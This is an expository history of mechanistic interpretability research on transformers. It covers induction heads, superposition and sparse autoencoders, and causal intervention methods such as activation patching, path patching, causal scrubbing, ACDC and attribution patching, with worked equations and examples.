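In every model with more than one layer, in-context learning improved abruptly early in training. Olsson and colleagues put this at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, or about 1 to 3 billion for the small models. The in-context learning score rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 and stayed there. A score of 0.4 means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, on a geometric average. Induction heads formed in the same period, which Olsson and colleagues called a phase change. The phase change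 also appears as a bump in the overall loss curve, and Olah had first noticed this bump in a two-layer model.

The models' predictions changed largely as expected if induction heads were responsible. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models got better at completing "Dursley" when the name came up again. They got worse at predicting "Potter" the first time "Mrs Potter" appeared, because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs".

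But the timing alone does not show that induction heads cause the improvement in in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the phase change may be the point at which a model first learns to use heads in sequence, in which case induction heads would form alongside other mechanisms that also improve in-context learning. The coincidence is also less striking in the large models, where the team had few points to compare.

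### Changing the models

The team therefore tried making induction heads easier to form. In one design, each head could blend the key at every position with the key at the position before,

$$k_j^{\text{new}}=\sigma(\alpha)\,k_j+\big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1},$$

where $k_j$ is the key at position $j$, $\alpha$ is a number learned in training, and $\sigma$ converts it to a value between 0 and 1. A head like this has direct access to the previous token and needs no help from an earlier layer. If induction heads cause the improvement, a one-layer model of this kind should go through the phase change, which ordinary one-layer models never do. It did, and a two-layer model went through it earlier than usual. The prediction could easily have failed, so this is better evidence than the coincidence in time. It shows that induction heads are enough to produce the jump in a small model, but a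 larger model may have other ways to get there.

The strongest evidence came from more than 50,000 ablations. In each, Olsson and colleagues set one head's output to zero and measured how the predictions changed, while keeping all attention patterns fixed as in a normal run. This hides the contribution of previous-token heads, which help an induction head by changing where it attends. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning seemed to come from induction heads. Removing most other heads raised the in-context learning score. The team's explanation is that some tokens can be predicted from either general knowledge or the context, so when an ablation damages general knowledge, the context improves predictions more. The score is therefore an imperfect measure of what a model learns from its context.

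Ablations were less conclusive in small models with MLP layers, because a head's contribution may depend on how neurons process it afterwards. The team did not run a complete set of ablations on the full-scale models, mainly because it would have taken too much computation. They estimated that a full set takes about 21 times as much computation for a model ten times as large.

### From small models to large ones

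The team had a few striking examples from its largest model, which had 13 billion parameters. One head that passed the test for induction heads also helped translate between English, French and German, by attending to the word in the earlier sentence that should be translated next. Another handled invented lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the line combines a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right type. Olsson and colleagues think such heads may follow a looser version of the same rule, looking for something similar to the current token and predicting something similar to what followed it.

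They called these examples anecdotal. The translation head also fits their definition less well than the others. Its copying score was only 0.20, compared with 0.89 for a head that copied text literally. The team suspected that later layers process its output before it affects the prediction.

Olsson and colleagues rated their evidence separately for small and large models. They rated the evidence that induction heads account for *most* in-context learning as strong and causal for small attention-only models, medium and causal for small models with MLP layers, and medium and correlational for large models. For the weaker claim that induction heads account for *some* of it, they had strong causal evidence in both kinds of small model. For large models, they also argued that a head which copies repeated sequences is bound to help with some predictions.

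Olsson and colleagues relied mainly on continuity to extend the stronger claim to large models. All the models with more than one layer went through the phase change, with similar scores before and after it, and the team saw no sign of a different mechanism taking over as models grew. The argument is reasonable, but measurements of overall behaviour might not reveal a change of mechanism. Larger models have many more heads, and the team acknowledged that heads working together in other ways could form at the same time and contribute more than induction heads do.

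The narrower claim that larger models contain heads with this behaviour had better support, including from outside Anthropic. Tom Lieberum, then a master's student at the University of Amsterdam, applied the behavioural test to publicly available models and found likely induction heads in GPT-2 XL and the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo. Working out how such heads work was much harder. Anthropic's team could not fully reverse-engineer the more abstract heads in its largest model because it had no good way to analyse the MLP layers, which hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

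## Why single neurons gave way to learned features, 2022

After its work on attention-only transformers, the Anthropic team still had to explain MLP layers. In the attention-only models, it could multiply weight matrices together until each product linked one token to another. The activation function in MLP layers prevents this, so the team had to work out what the neurons represent before it could interpret the weights.

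This first step usually failed in language models, because most of their neurons seemed to be polysemantic. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, called the problem a major blocker. Olah's group had suggested two remedies in 2020, training a model with less superposition or looking for the features afterwards, and Elhage and Hume's team expected the first to be easier.

### Softmax linear units

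The team therefore changed the activation function. The softmax linear unit, or SoLU, makes the neurons in a layer compete instead of treating each one separately:

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i\,\frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}.$$

If one neuron has the value 4 and three others have 0, the 4 comes out as about 3.8. If all four are 1, each comes out as ¼. A feature with its own neuron therefore keeps most of its strength, while a feature spread over many neurons loses most of it. This pushes training toward lining features up with neurons.

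Used alone, SoLU made neurons look much easier to interpret, but models with it performed like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. The team fixed this performance loss by adding a LayerNorm, which rescales a vector to a standard size, after the SoLU. With both changes, models of up to 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters performed about as well as ordinary models of the same size.

To measure the gain, three of the authors judged 60 neurons from each of ten models, five with SoLU and five without, not knowing which model each neuron came from. They spent a minute or two per neuron reading about 20 passages on which it fired strongly, and marked it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest firings. In models of 1 to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to about 60%. In the 64-layer model, the share was 33% without SoLU and 42%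 with it, a difference of about five neurons that could easily be due to chance. Elhage and colleagues didn't know why the gain shrank, but suggested that neurons in larger models might represent more sophisticated concepts that take longer to recognise.

The researchers later lost confidence in the measure. It covers only strong firings, and they came to doubt that a neuron with one meaning when it fires strongly usually has one meaning overall. This matters particularly for SoLU, which could make the strongest firings cleaner without improving the rest much.

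SoLU still gave the team its first real view of MLP neurons. Early layers seemed to assemble tokens into meaningful units. For example, one neuron responded to the word "die" in German, another in Dutch and a third in Afrikaans. In a one-layer model, the team could also check an interpretation against the weights, because each neuron affects the output directly. One neuron fired on text in base64, a code that writes data as letters and digits. Its output weights raised the scores of random-looking mixed-case tokens and lowered those of common English words.

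### Where the other features went

When a feature is spread over many neurons, SoLU shrinks the whole vector, but the added LayerNorm then scales it up again. Features that don't line up with neurons can therefore get through as patterns of small activations, and someone who looks only at the SoLU activations will miss them.

The team found some signs of this. One author sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts. Weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text after the LayerNorm than before it. The sorting wasn't blind and covered only one neuron, so the result is suggestive at best.

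Elhage and colleagues also saw the performance figures as evidence for superposition, because models got worse when SoLU discouraged superposition and recovered when LayerNorm allowed it again. The argument has some force, but the team had originally added LayerNorm because it thought this might improve training, and that could explain part of the recovery. They called the evidence circumstantial, and said researchers had until then favoured superposition mainly because it seemed more plausible than the alternatives.

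### A model small enough to show superposition

Three months later, the team published a more direct demonstration in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). They built networks whose features they knew because they had invented them.

A space of $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ perpendicular directions, but for far more that are nearly perpendicular. If features use these nearly perpendicular directions, each active feature looks like a slight activation of others, which the paper calls interference. This does little harm if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time. Many features of language are sparse. For instance, most tokens don't refer to Martin Luther King.

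The toy model compresses $n$ feature values into $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then tries to recover them:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h+b)=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx+b).$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $b$ is a list of constants called biases. Column $W_i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction that stands for feature $i$. Written out for one feature, the output is

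$$x'_i=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\|W_i\|^2x_i+\sum_{j\neq i}(W_i\cdot W_j)\,x_j+b_i\Big),$$

where the first term is the signal and the sum is interference from other features. In the training data, each $x_i$ is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Training minimises

$$L=\sum_x\sum_i I_i\,(x_i-x'_i)^2,$$

where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$.

In one experiment the team gave the model five dimensions to represent 20 features of decreasing importance. When every feature was always active, the model used one dimension for each of the five most important features and did not store the rest. As the team made features sparser, the model began to store additional ones in pairs pointing in opposite directions, starting with the less important. At high sparsity it stored all of its features in superposition. A version without the ReLU stored only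 the five most important features at every level of sparsity.

To see why the ReLU matters, suppose that only feature $i$ is active, with value 1. The interference then adds

$$\sum_{j\neq i} I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_j\cdot W_i+b_j)^2$$

to the loss. If two directions have a negative overlap, the ReLU sets the unwanted output to zero and the interference costs nothing. A negative bias can also cancel small positive overlaps. Without the ReLU, positive and negative overlaps both add to the loss, and storing more features than dimensions is never worthwhile. Inputs with several active features are messier, but they become rare as sparsity rises.

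### Five features in two dimensions

One simple case has five equally important features and two dimensions. When each feature is active 5% of the time, the best solution places the features' directions at the corners of a regular pentagon.

Take directions of length 1, with neighbours 72° apart. The overlap between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for the others. If feature 1 is active with value 1, then before the bias and the ReLU the five outputs are

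$$(1,\;0.31,\;-0.81,\;-0.81,\;0.31).$$

A bias of −0.31 brings the neighbours down to zero and the ReLU sets the negative numbers to zero, which leaves 0.69 on feature 1 and zero on the others. The right feature is active, but its value is too low. Trained models compensate by making the directions longer. With a length of 1.2 and a bias of −0.45, for example, an input of 1 comes back as 0.99, though smaller inputs still come back too low.

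Going back to directions of length 1, the same arithmetic shows what happens when two features are active together:

| Output for | Only 1 active | 1 and 2 active | 1 and 3 active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Feature 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| Feature 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neighbouring features can be active together without causing errors, but when features 1 and 3 are both active, the model outputs feature 2 instead of either. If each feature is active 5% of the time, two or more are active together in about 2% of inputs. Storing only two features would avoid these errors, but the model would get the other three wrong whenever they were active.

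Interference also affects the weights between features, so some connections a researcher finds in a network may be side effects of it. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, consider this a central obstacle to explaining a model's behaviour in general rather than on one prompt at a time.

### How far the toy results reach

The change from ignoring a feature to storing it in superposition was abrupt. The team studied two features in a single dimension, which leaves three obvious options: keep the first, keep the second, or store both in opposite directions. The loss for each option can be calculated exactly. As sparsity or importance varies, the loss curves cross, and the best option switches where they cross.

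When many features were equally important, their directions also formed regular shapes such as triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. Elhage and colleagues thought there was a good chance that this was partly a quirk of the toy model.

In another experiment, the team tested whether a network can calculate with features in superposition as well as store them. They trained networks with 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features. A ReLU network can calculate one absolute value with two neurons, since $|x|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, so 40 dedicated neurons can handle only 20 features. When the features were dense, each neuron served a single feature. As the features became sparser, more neurons served several, until all were highly polysemantic. At intermediate sparsity, the same network had both kinds of neuron, and the most important features tended to have dedicated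 neurons.

This resembles real networks, where readable and polysemantic neurons often sit in the same layer. Elhage and colleagues also noted that InceptionV1 has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers, where one would expect features to be rarer. But researchers knew about these patterns before anyone built the toy model, so the patterns are weaker support for it than a successful prediction would be. The experiments also assume that features are sparse, outnumber the dimensions and differ in importance. They show that ordinary training can produce superposition under those conditions, but not that production models meet them, which researchers studied later.

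Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced some of the toy model's main results, which makes a bug unlikely. Redwood's Kshitij Sachan added that the conditions for superposition looked quite different with activation functions other than ReLU. Modern transformers seldom use a plain ReLU, so the toy model's exact thresholds may not apply to them.

### The proposed remedies

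"Toy Models of Superposition" (2022) proposed three approaches to listing every feature in a model. With a complete list, researchers might be able to show that features connected with deception play no part in certain circuits.

One approach was to train models without superposition. In the toy models, this took only a penalty on the total size of the hidden activations, though it raised the loss. The loss could rise a lot in a language model, because so much of what it learns appears rarely in the training data. For example, language models had information about several members of the team, who the team guessed were mentioned less than once in a million tokens. Mixture-of-experts models might limit the increase, because they use only some blocks of neurons for each token and so can add neurons with little extra compute. Adam Jermyn, Evan Hubinger and Nicholas Schiefer later trained toy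 models in which each neuron had a single meaning, and suggested that in some cases this might not raise the loss at all.

The second approach was to leave the model unchanged and find an overcomplete basis for its activations, meaning a set with more directions than the activations have dimensions. This can't harm the model, but nobody knows in advance how many directions to look for, and the calculation is enormous. For a large language model, the team imagined starting from a table of millions of neurons by billions of tokens and looking for perhaps a thousand times as many features as neurons. The third approach combined the other two by training a model with somewhat less superposition and then decoding what remained.

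Most later work followed the second approach, which the SoLU paper had predicted would be harder. Researchers may also have given up on neurons too readily. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's activity can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with sparse autoencoder features, and traces circuits directly through the neurons.

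### Older sources of the idea

Finding an overcomplete basis was already a standard problem in other fields. Neuroscientists call it sparse coding and computer scientists usually call it dictionary learning. Given many activation vectors $a$, the aim is to find directions $d_1, d_2, \dots$ such that

$$a \approx \sum_i f_i\,d_i,$$

with only a few of the coefficients $f_i$ above zero for any one vector. The directions make up the dictionary.

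Olshausen and Field used sparse coding in 1996 to model the primary visual cortex. Applied to natural images, the method produces small oriented edge detectors much like those in the early layers of image classifiers. Barez and colleagues list Andrew Ng's 2011 work among the steps between this work and sparse autoencoders. In Olshausen and Field's model, the neurons are the sparse code for an image. Interpretability researchers instead treat a transformer's neurons as dense data and look for a sparse code behind them.

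Others had already applied the idea to language. Sanjeev Arora and his co-workers suggested that the vector for a word with several meanings is a superposition of vectors for the separate meanings, then described word vectors as sparse combinations of "atoms of discourse". Elhage and colleagues know of no earlier reference to superposition in artificial neural networks. In 2021 Zeyu Yun, Yubei Chen, Olshausen and Yann LeCun applied dictionary learning to the internal representations of a transformer.

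The small-model researchers explained when superposition should occur and showed that it did occur in toy networks, though they invented neither the hypothesis nor the method for decoding superposition. They also persuaded other interpretability researchers that the problem was worth working on, and the first results followed within months.

### The interim report of December 2022

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge at the AI safety company Conjecture took up the second approach in response to the toy-model paper. They published their first results in *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*.

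Like Anthropic's team, they started with invented features, so that they could check the answer. They generated a set of directions, combined a few at a time to make artificial activations, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the results. For each activation vector $a$, the autoencoder calculates a list of non-negative coefficients $f$, and training minimises

$$\Big\|a-\sum_i f_i\,d_i\Big\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i .$$

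The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector. The second, an L1 penalty, pushes coefficients towards zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two.

The autoencoder recovered directions almost identical to the ones the researchers had generated. They had half expected such a simple method to fail, and more elaborate sparse-coding algorithms were available. But the test was favourable, because the artificial data had exactly the structure that the method assumes.

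Sharkey, Braun and Millidge also looked for ways to estimate the number of features. One was to train autoencoders of different sizes and compare the directions they learned, because they expected real features to turn up repeatedly. This and two other methods looked promising on the artificial data. When the team tried its autoencoders on activations from a small language model, the results were inconclusive, possibly because the autoencoders were too small or hadn't been trained for long enough.

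## Causal interventions on language models, 2020–2023

While Anthropic and Conjecture looked for better units than neurons, other researchers, many from natural language processing, tested what the existing units do by changing their activations and measuring the effect on the output. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers studying the internals of language networks and of vision networks at first worked in separate communities, although they asked related questions and sometimes used similar techniques.

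Language researchers had relied heavily on probing, which means training a small classifier to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may never use it. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) traces the alternative, causal intervention, to 2017 and 2018, when a few researchers began forcing individual neurons on or off. A 2020 study of gender bias in GPT-2 made such methods much better known.

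### Causal mediation and causal tracing

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) borrowed its method from statistics. Suppose a drug gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which also affects their illness. The drug then has an indirect effect on the illness through the aspirin and a direct effect by every other route. Vig and colleagues treated a neuron or attention head as the mediator, the role aspirin plays in this example.

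Given "The nurse said that", GPT-2 put a probability of 3.1% on "he" and 22.4% on "she", a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio was 13.1. To find out how much of this change passes through one neuron $z$, the team ran the "nurse" prompt but set $z$ to its value on the "man" prompt. If $y$ is the ratio of the two probabilities, the indirect effect is

$$\mathrm{IE}(z)=\frac{y(\text{nurse},\; z=z_{\text{man}})}{y(\text{nurse})}-1 .$$

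To measure the direct effect, researchers do the opposite experiment and run the "man" prompt with $z$ held at its "nurse" value. They can run the same model on the same sentence as often as necessary, whereas in medicine nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

The effects were concentrated in a few components. In tests on longer sentences, changing the attention of 10 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads had as much effect as changing all of them. The team found no such concentration in a model with random weights, so training must have produced it.

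In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues used a similar method, causal tracing, to look for where a model stores facts. They ran each prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", three times. The first run was normal, and the model answered "Seattle". In the second, they added random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which usually made the answer wrong. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one internal vector to its value from the first run, then measured how much of the correct answer's probability this recovered.

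In GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring a single vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points. Restoring only an MLP layer's output at that token brought back up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the model recall facts about the subject, and that attention later moves this information to the end of the prompt.

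Meng and colleagues then tested this idea with ROME, a method that changes the weights of one middle MLP layer so that the subject's name retrieves a different fact. In one test, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time, compared with 99.6% after ordinary retraining of a single layer. Better evidence for ROME was that its edits also worked on rephrased questions without changing answers about other subjects. But a successful edit doesn't show where the model had stored the original fact. The researchers themselves suspected that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well.

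### Activation patching as a procedure

Most later work uses the same basic procedure, activation patching. It has four steps:

1. Choose a clean prompt that produces the behaviour, and an altered prompt that differs in the respect under study.
2. Run the model on both and save the activations.
3. Run the clean prompt again, but replace one activation with its value from the altered prompt, and let the model recalculate everything that depends on it.
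4. Measure how much the output has changed.

The measurement in the last step needs a metric. A common one is the logit difference, the model's score for the correct token minus its score for a particular wrong one. (A logit is the score that a model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities.)

The swap can also go the other way, putting clean activations into a run on the altered prompt, as in causal tracing. The two directions can give different results. If either of two heads is enough to produce the behaviour, corrupting one changes little, but restoring one brings the behaviour back. If the model needs both heads, corrupting one breaks the behaviour, and restoring one may have no effect.

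Researchers also have to choose a replacement for the original activation. Zero is the simplest choice, and Olsson and colleagues had used it to ablate induction heads. But later layers may never have received a zero from that component in training, so they may fail for reasons unrelated to the component's function. An average over many prompts has a milder form of the same problem. An activation from another real prompt is at least one that the component can produce.

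### A circuit for completing a sentence

*Interpretability in the Wild*, by a team at Redwood Research, combined the mediation work with Anthropic's analysis of transformers. The team described its main technique as a generalisation of Vig's method, used Elhage's notation for attention heads, and tested for induction heads in the way Olsson had proposed.

The task is called indirect object identification (IOI) because the missing word in "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave the bag to" is the indirect object, "Anna". The team generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher score than the repeated name in 99.3% of cases, with an average logit difference of 3.56. For the altered prompts, the team put three unrelated names into the same templates, which kept the grammar but removed the information needed for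 the task.

Ordinary patching measures a head's total effect, including its effects through other heads. The Redwood team introduced path patching to isolate one connection, from a sending head to a receiver, using four runs. The first two save the activations on the original and altered prompts. In the third, the sender takes its altered value while all other heads stay fixed at their original values, and the team records the receiver's resulting input. The fourth run processes the original prompt normally, except that the receiver gets this recorded input. A sharp fall in the logit difference in this last run means that the path matters.

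The team worked backwards from the output. It first looked for heads that affect the final scores directly, then for heads that change where those heads attend, and so on. This produced 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class | Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | At "went", record that the token before was "Tom" |
| Induction heads | 4 | At the second "Tom", attend to "went" and signal a repetition |
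| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | At the second "Tom", attend to the first "Tom" and signal a repetition |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At the final "to", steer later heads away from "Tom" |
| Name movers | 3 | At the final "to", attend to "Anna" and raise its score |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Attend to names as name movers do, but lower their scores |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Mostly take over when the name movers are missing |

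Some of these heads fit their class only roughly. The induction heads passed Olsson's test on repeated random tokens, but in this circuit they helped send the position of the repeated name to later heads, rather than predicting the word that had followed "Tom" last time.

The team also examined what the S-inhibition heads pass on, by patching in their outputs from specially constructed sentences. Scrambling the identity of the repeated name lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 2.45. Reversing the information about its position lowered the difference to −0.99, meaning the model gave the wrong name a higher logit than the right one. The heads therefore pass on both kinds of information, and position has the larger effect.

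To the team's surprise, knocking out all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because backup heads took over. The team guessed that the backup heads resulted from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network, but did not test this. Backup heads are a problem for any method that knocks out one component at a time, because a head that matters a great deal in normal operation can still appear unimportant.

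### How good is the explanation?

The Redwood team proposed three criteria for judging a circuit. Let $M$ be the full model and $C$ the circuit. For a given set of heads, $F$ is the average logit difference that remains after replacing everything outside the set with its average on the altered prompts.

The first criterion, faithfulness, requires $|F(M)-F(C)|$ to be small. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference. This is a rather weak test, because a simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative name movers, had a smaller gap of 0.1.

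Completeness requires the circuit and the model to react similarly to damage. For every set $K$ of heads in the circuit,

$$|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$$

should be small. If a model has two identical circuits for a task, finding one of them is enough for faithfulness. But removing that one leaves an explanation with nothing in it, while the model still works.

There are too many sets to test them all. The gap was small when the team removed random sets or whole classes of heads. But when the team chose heads one at a time to make the gap as large as possible, it found sets with gaps of up to 3.09, which is most of the original logit difference of 3.56. The circuit therefore fails the completeness test. Most of the sets with large gaps mixed heads from several classes in ways the team couldn't interpret.

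For minimality, each head $v$ must make a difference after the removal of some set $K$ of other heads, as measured by

$$|F(C\setminus(K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)|.$$

Every head passed because each changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value, though some changed it by little more than that.

The team's successful prediction about the model's errors was a better sign that they had understood something real. If the model relies on detecting repeated names, repeating the correct name as well should cause errors. After the team inserted a sentence such as "Anna had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence repeating "Tom" instead had no such effect. The team acknowledged that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

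The explanation also leaves out the MLP layers. Knocking out any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but knocking out all of those layers together destroyed the behaviour. GPT-2 small's circuit has nevertheless remained a standard test case, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it.

### Causal scrubbing

Patching usually damages a component to show that it matters. In 2022 Lawrence Chan and others at Redwood proposed causal scrubbing, which tests an explanation of *how* it matters. Such an explanation normally implies that some differences between inputs are irrelevant to the component. If the explanation is right, swapping the component's activations between inputs that differ only in those ways should not change the model's behaviour.

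If the duplicate-token heads signal only where the repeated name is, their activations on a sentence about Anna and Tom should be interchangeable with those on a sentence about Ruth and Sam that has the repetition in the same place. The IOI study had made a similar swap for the duplicate-token and induction heads together, and the logit difference hardly changed.

Causal scrubbing makes all such swaps at once. The researcher draws a diagram of the supposed computation, matches each node to a part of the model, and specifies what each node calculates from the input. The algorithm then works backwards from the output:

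1. Pick an input $x$ with a known correct answer.
2. For each component that feeds the output and appears in the diagram, pick another input at random from those that give its node the same value as $x$ does. For components outside the diagram, pick any input at random.
3. For each component in the diagram, do the same with the components that feed it, using its newly chosen input in place of $x$. Continue back to the start of the model.
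4. Calculate the output from this mixture of activations and measure the loss on the correct answer for $x$.

The usual score is the share of performance that survives,

$$\frac{L_{\text{random}}-L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}}-L_{\text{model}}},$$

where $L_{\text{random}}$ is the loss when the model's outputs are paired with the answers to random other inputs. If the model's loss is 2, the random loss is 4 and the scrubbed loss is 2.5, the explanation recovers 75%.

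A low score means the explanation treats as irrelevant something the model uses. A high score is harder to interpret, because a vague explanation allows few swaps. For example, the claim that every component depends on the entire input allows no swaps, so it scores 100% without explaining anything. Redwood's results with the method contributed to its later move away from this kind of research.

### Automating the search

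Finding the IOI circuit took a lot of manual work. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) divided the usual procedure into three steps: choosing a behaviour with a dataset and metric, choosing the units to study, and patching repeatedly until only the important connections remain. Its algorithm, ACDC, automates the third step. Arthur Conmy had also worked on the IOI study.

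ACDC treats the model as a graph whose nodes are components, with an edge from each component to every later one that can read its output. The algorithm starts from the output and visits each node in turn. For every edge into that node, it substitutes the activation from the altered prompt and measures how far the model's predictions move from the original ones, usually by KL divergence. If the substitution increases this difference by less than a threshold $\tau$, the algorithm removes the edge permanently.

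In one task, GPT-2 small has to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a two-digit number above 17. For this task, ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand, and they covered all five of its component types.

However, ACDC tends to miss components that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers, and its results depend heavily on the choice of threshold, metric and altered prompts. The team also tested it on two tiny transformers whose weights were compiled from a known program, so the correct circuits were known. ACDC did poorly on both when it patched in activations from altered prompts, but recovered both circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros. For the other tasks, the team could only compare ACDC's results with circuits that people had found earlier, which may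 contain unnecessary edges or miss important ones. Researchers therefore still have to verify and interpret the circuits that ACDC proposes.

### Estimating all the patches at once

Patching also takes a lot of compute. Testing each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads at each position of a 15-token prompt takes $144\times15=2{,}160$ forward passes, or runs of the model. ACDC runs a separate pass for every edge. A model with 80 layers of 64 heads has 5,120 heads, and patching each of them at 100 positions would take 512,000 passes for a single pair of prompts.

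Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, estimates all these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass, according to the review *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025). The forward passes give each component's activation on the original prompt, $a$, and on the altered prompt, $a'$. The backward pass calculates how quickly the metric $m$ changes with every activation in the original run. The estimated effect of replacing $a$ with $a'$ is

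$$\Delta m \approx (a'-a)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}.$$

Take a component with only two numbers as its output, $a=(2,\,1)$ and $a'=(0.5,\,1.4)$, and a gradient of $(0.8,\,-0.5)$. The estimate is

$$(-1.5)(0.8)+(0.4)(-0.5)=-1.4 .$$

If the logit difference was 3.5, attribution patching predicts that it would fall to 2.1.

The formula is very close to the one Olah's group used on InceptionV1 in 2018, which multiplied an activation by its gradient. That product equals, up to sign, the formula's estimate of the effect of replacing the activation with zero. But methods of this kind were common, and Michel, Levy and Neubig had used gradients in 2019 to choose which attention heads to remove from a language model, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the idea came from the vision work.

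*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) applied the estimate to edges. Edge attribution patching scores every edge in the model and keeps the $k$ highest-scoring edges. It can't use KL divergence as its metric, because KL divergence is at its minimum of zero in the unpatched model. The gradient there is also zero, so every edge would get a score of zero.

### When the estimate fails

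The estimate assumes that the metric changes at a constant rate from $a$ to $a'$. This is often false for attention. Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens, and let $z$ be the first token's attention score minus the second's. The first token's share is $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. If a patch changes $z$ from 5 to −5, the share falls from 0.993 to 0.007. But the slope at $z=5$ is only 0.0066, so attribution patching would estimate a change of $-10\times0.0066=-0.07$ instead of −0.99 and miss that the head's attention has moved almost entirely to the second token.

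Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identified two kinds of failure that make AtP overlook important components, and corrected both. One occurs where the attention curve is flat. Their corrected version, AtP*, recalculates the attention shares exactly when it patches a query or key, and uses the linear estimate only for later effects.

The second failure occurs when positive and negative effects cancel in the estimate. A component may raise the metric by 1.0 directly and lower it by 0.7 through a later layer, for a true effect of 0.3. If the linear estimates of the two parts are 0.9 and −0.9, the component appears to do nothing. AtP* repeats the backward pass with the gradient through one layer blocked each time, then averages the sizes of the estimates. Blocking the layer that carries the negative effect gives an estimate of 0.9, so the average is no longer zero. This requires extra backward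 passes, but still far fewer passes than patching every component. Kramár and colleagues found that even the uncorrected method beat the other fast alternatives they tried, and that AtP* improved on it.

Integrated gradients offer another remedy, which Hanna and others added to edge attribution patching. Instead of measuring the slope only at $a$, the method averages it at several points on the way to $a'$:

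$$\Delta m\approx(a'-a)\cdot\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{a+\alpha_k(a'-a)},$$

where each $\alpha_k$ is a fraction between 0 and 1. In the attention example, taking the slope at $z=4,\,2,\,0,\,-2$ and $-4$ gives an average of 0.099 and an estimated change of −0.99, which is almost exactly right. A real model is less convenient. In the version that *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) describes, each run partly applies every patch at once, so a component's score also depends on how far the others have moved. Each extra point also needs its own forward and backward pass.

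### The test on Chinchilla

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) tried these methods on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They used multiple-choice questions, which the model has to answer with the letter A, B, C or D. This task required a large model. The 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla chose the right letter 26% of the time, which is about chance, although it did somewhat better when the team scored the text of the answers instead. The 70-billion-parameter model chose the right letter 68% of the time. The team studied how the model finds the letter for an answer, but not how it knows the answer.

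To avoid patching everything, the team first looked for components that write directly to the output. Since the final residual stream is a sum, one run shows what each component adds to the score of each letter:

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{r}\,W_U f,$$

where $f$ is the component's output, $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, and $r$ is the factor by which the model rescales the stream at the end. The team subtracted the average over the four letters, because it wanted to know how the model chooses between them. Just 45 components, made up of 32 attention heads and 13 MLP layers, accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. Patching all 45 together into a run on a different question recovered most of the model's performance on the question they came from.

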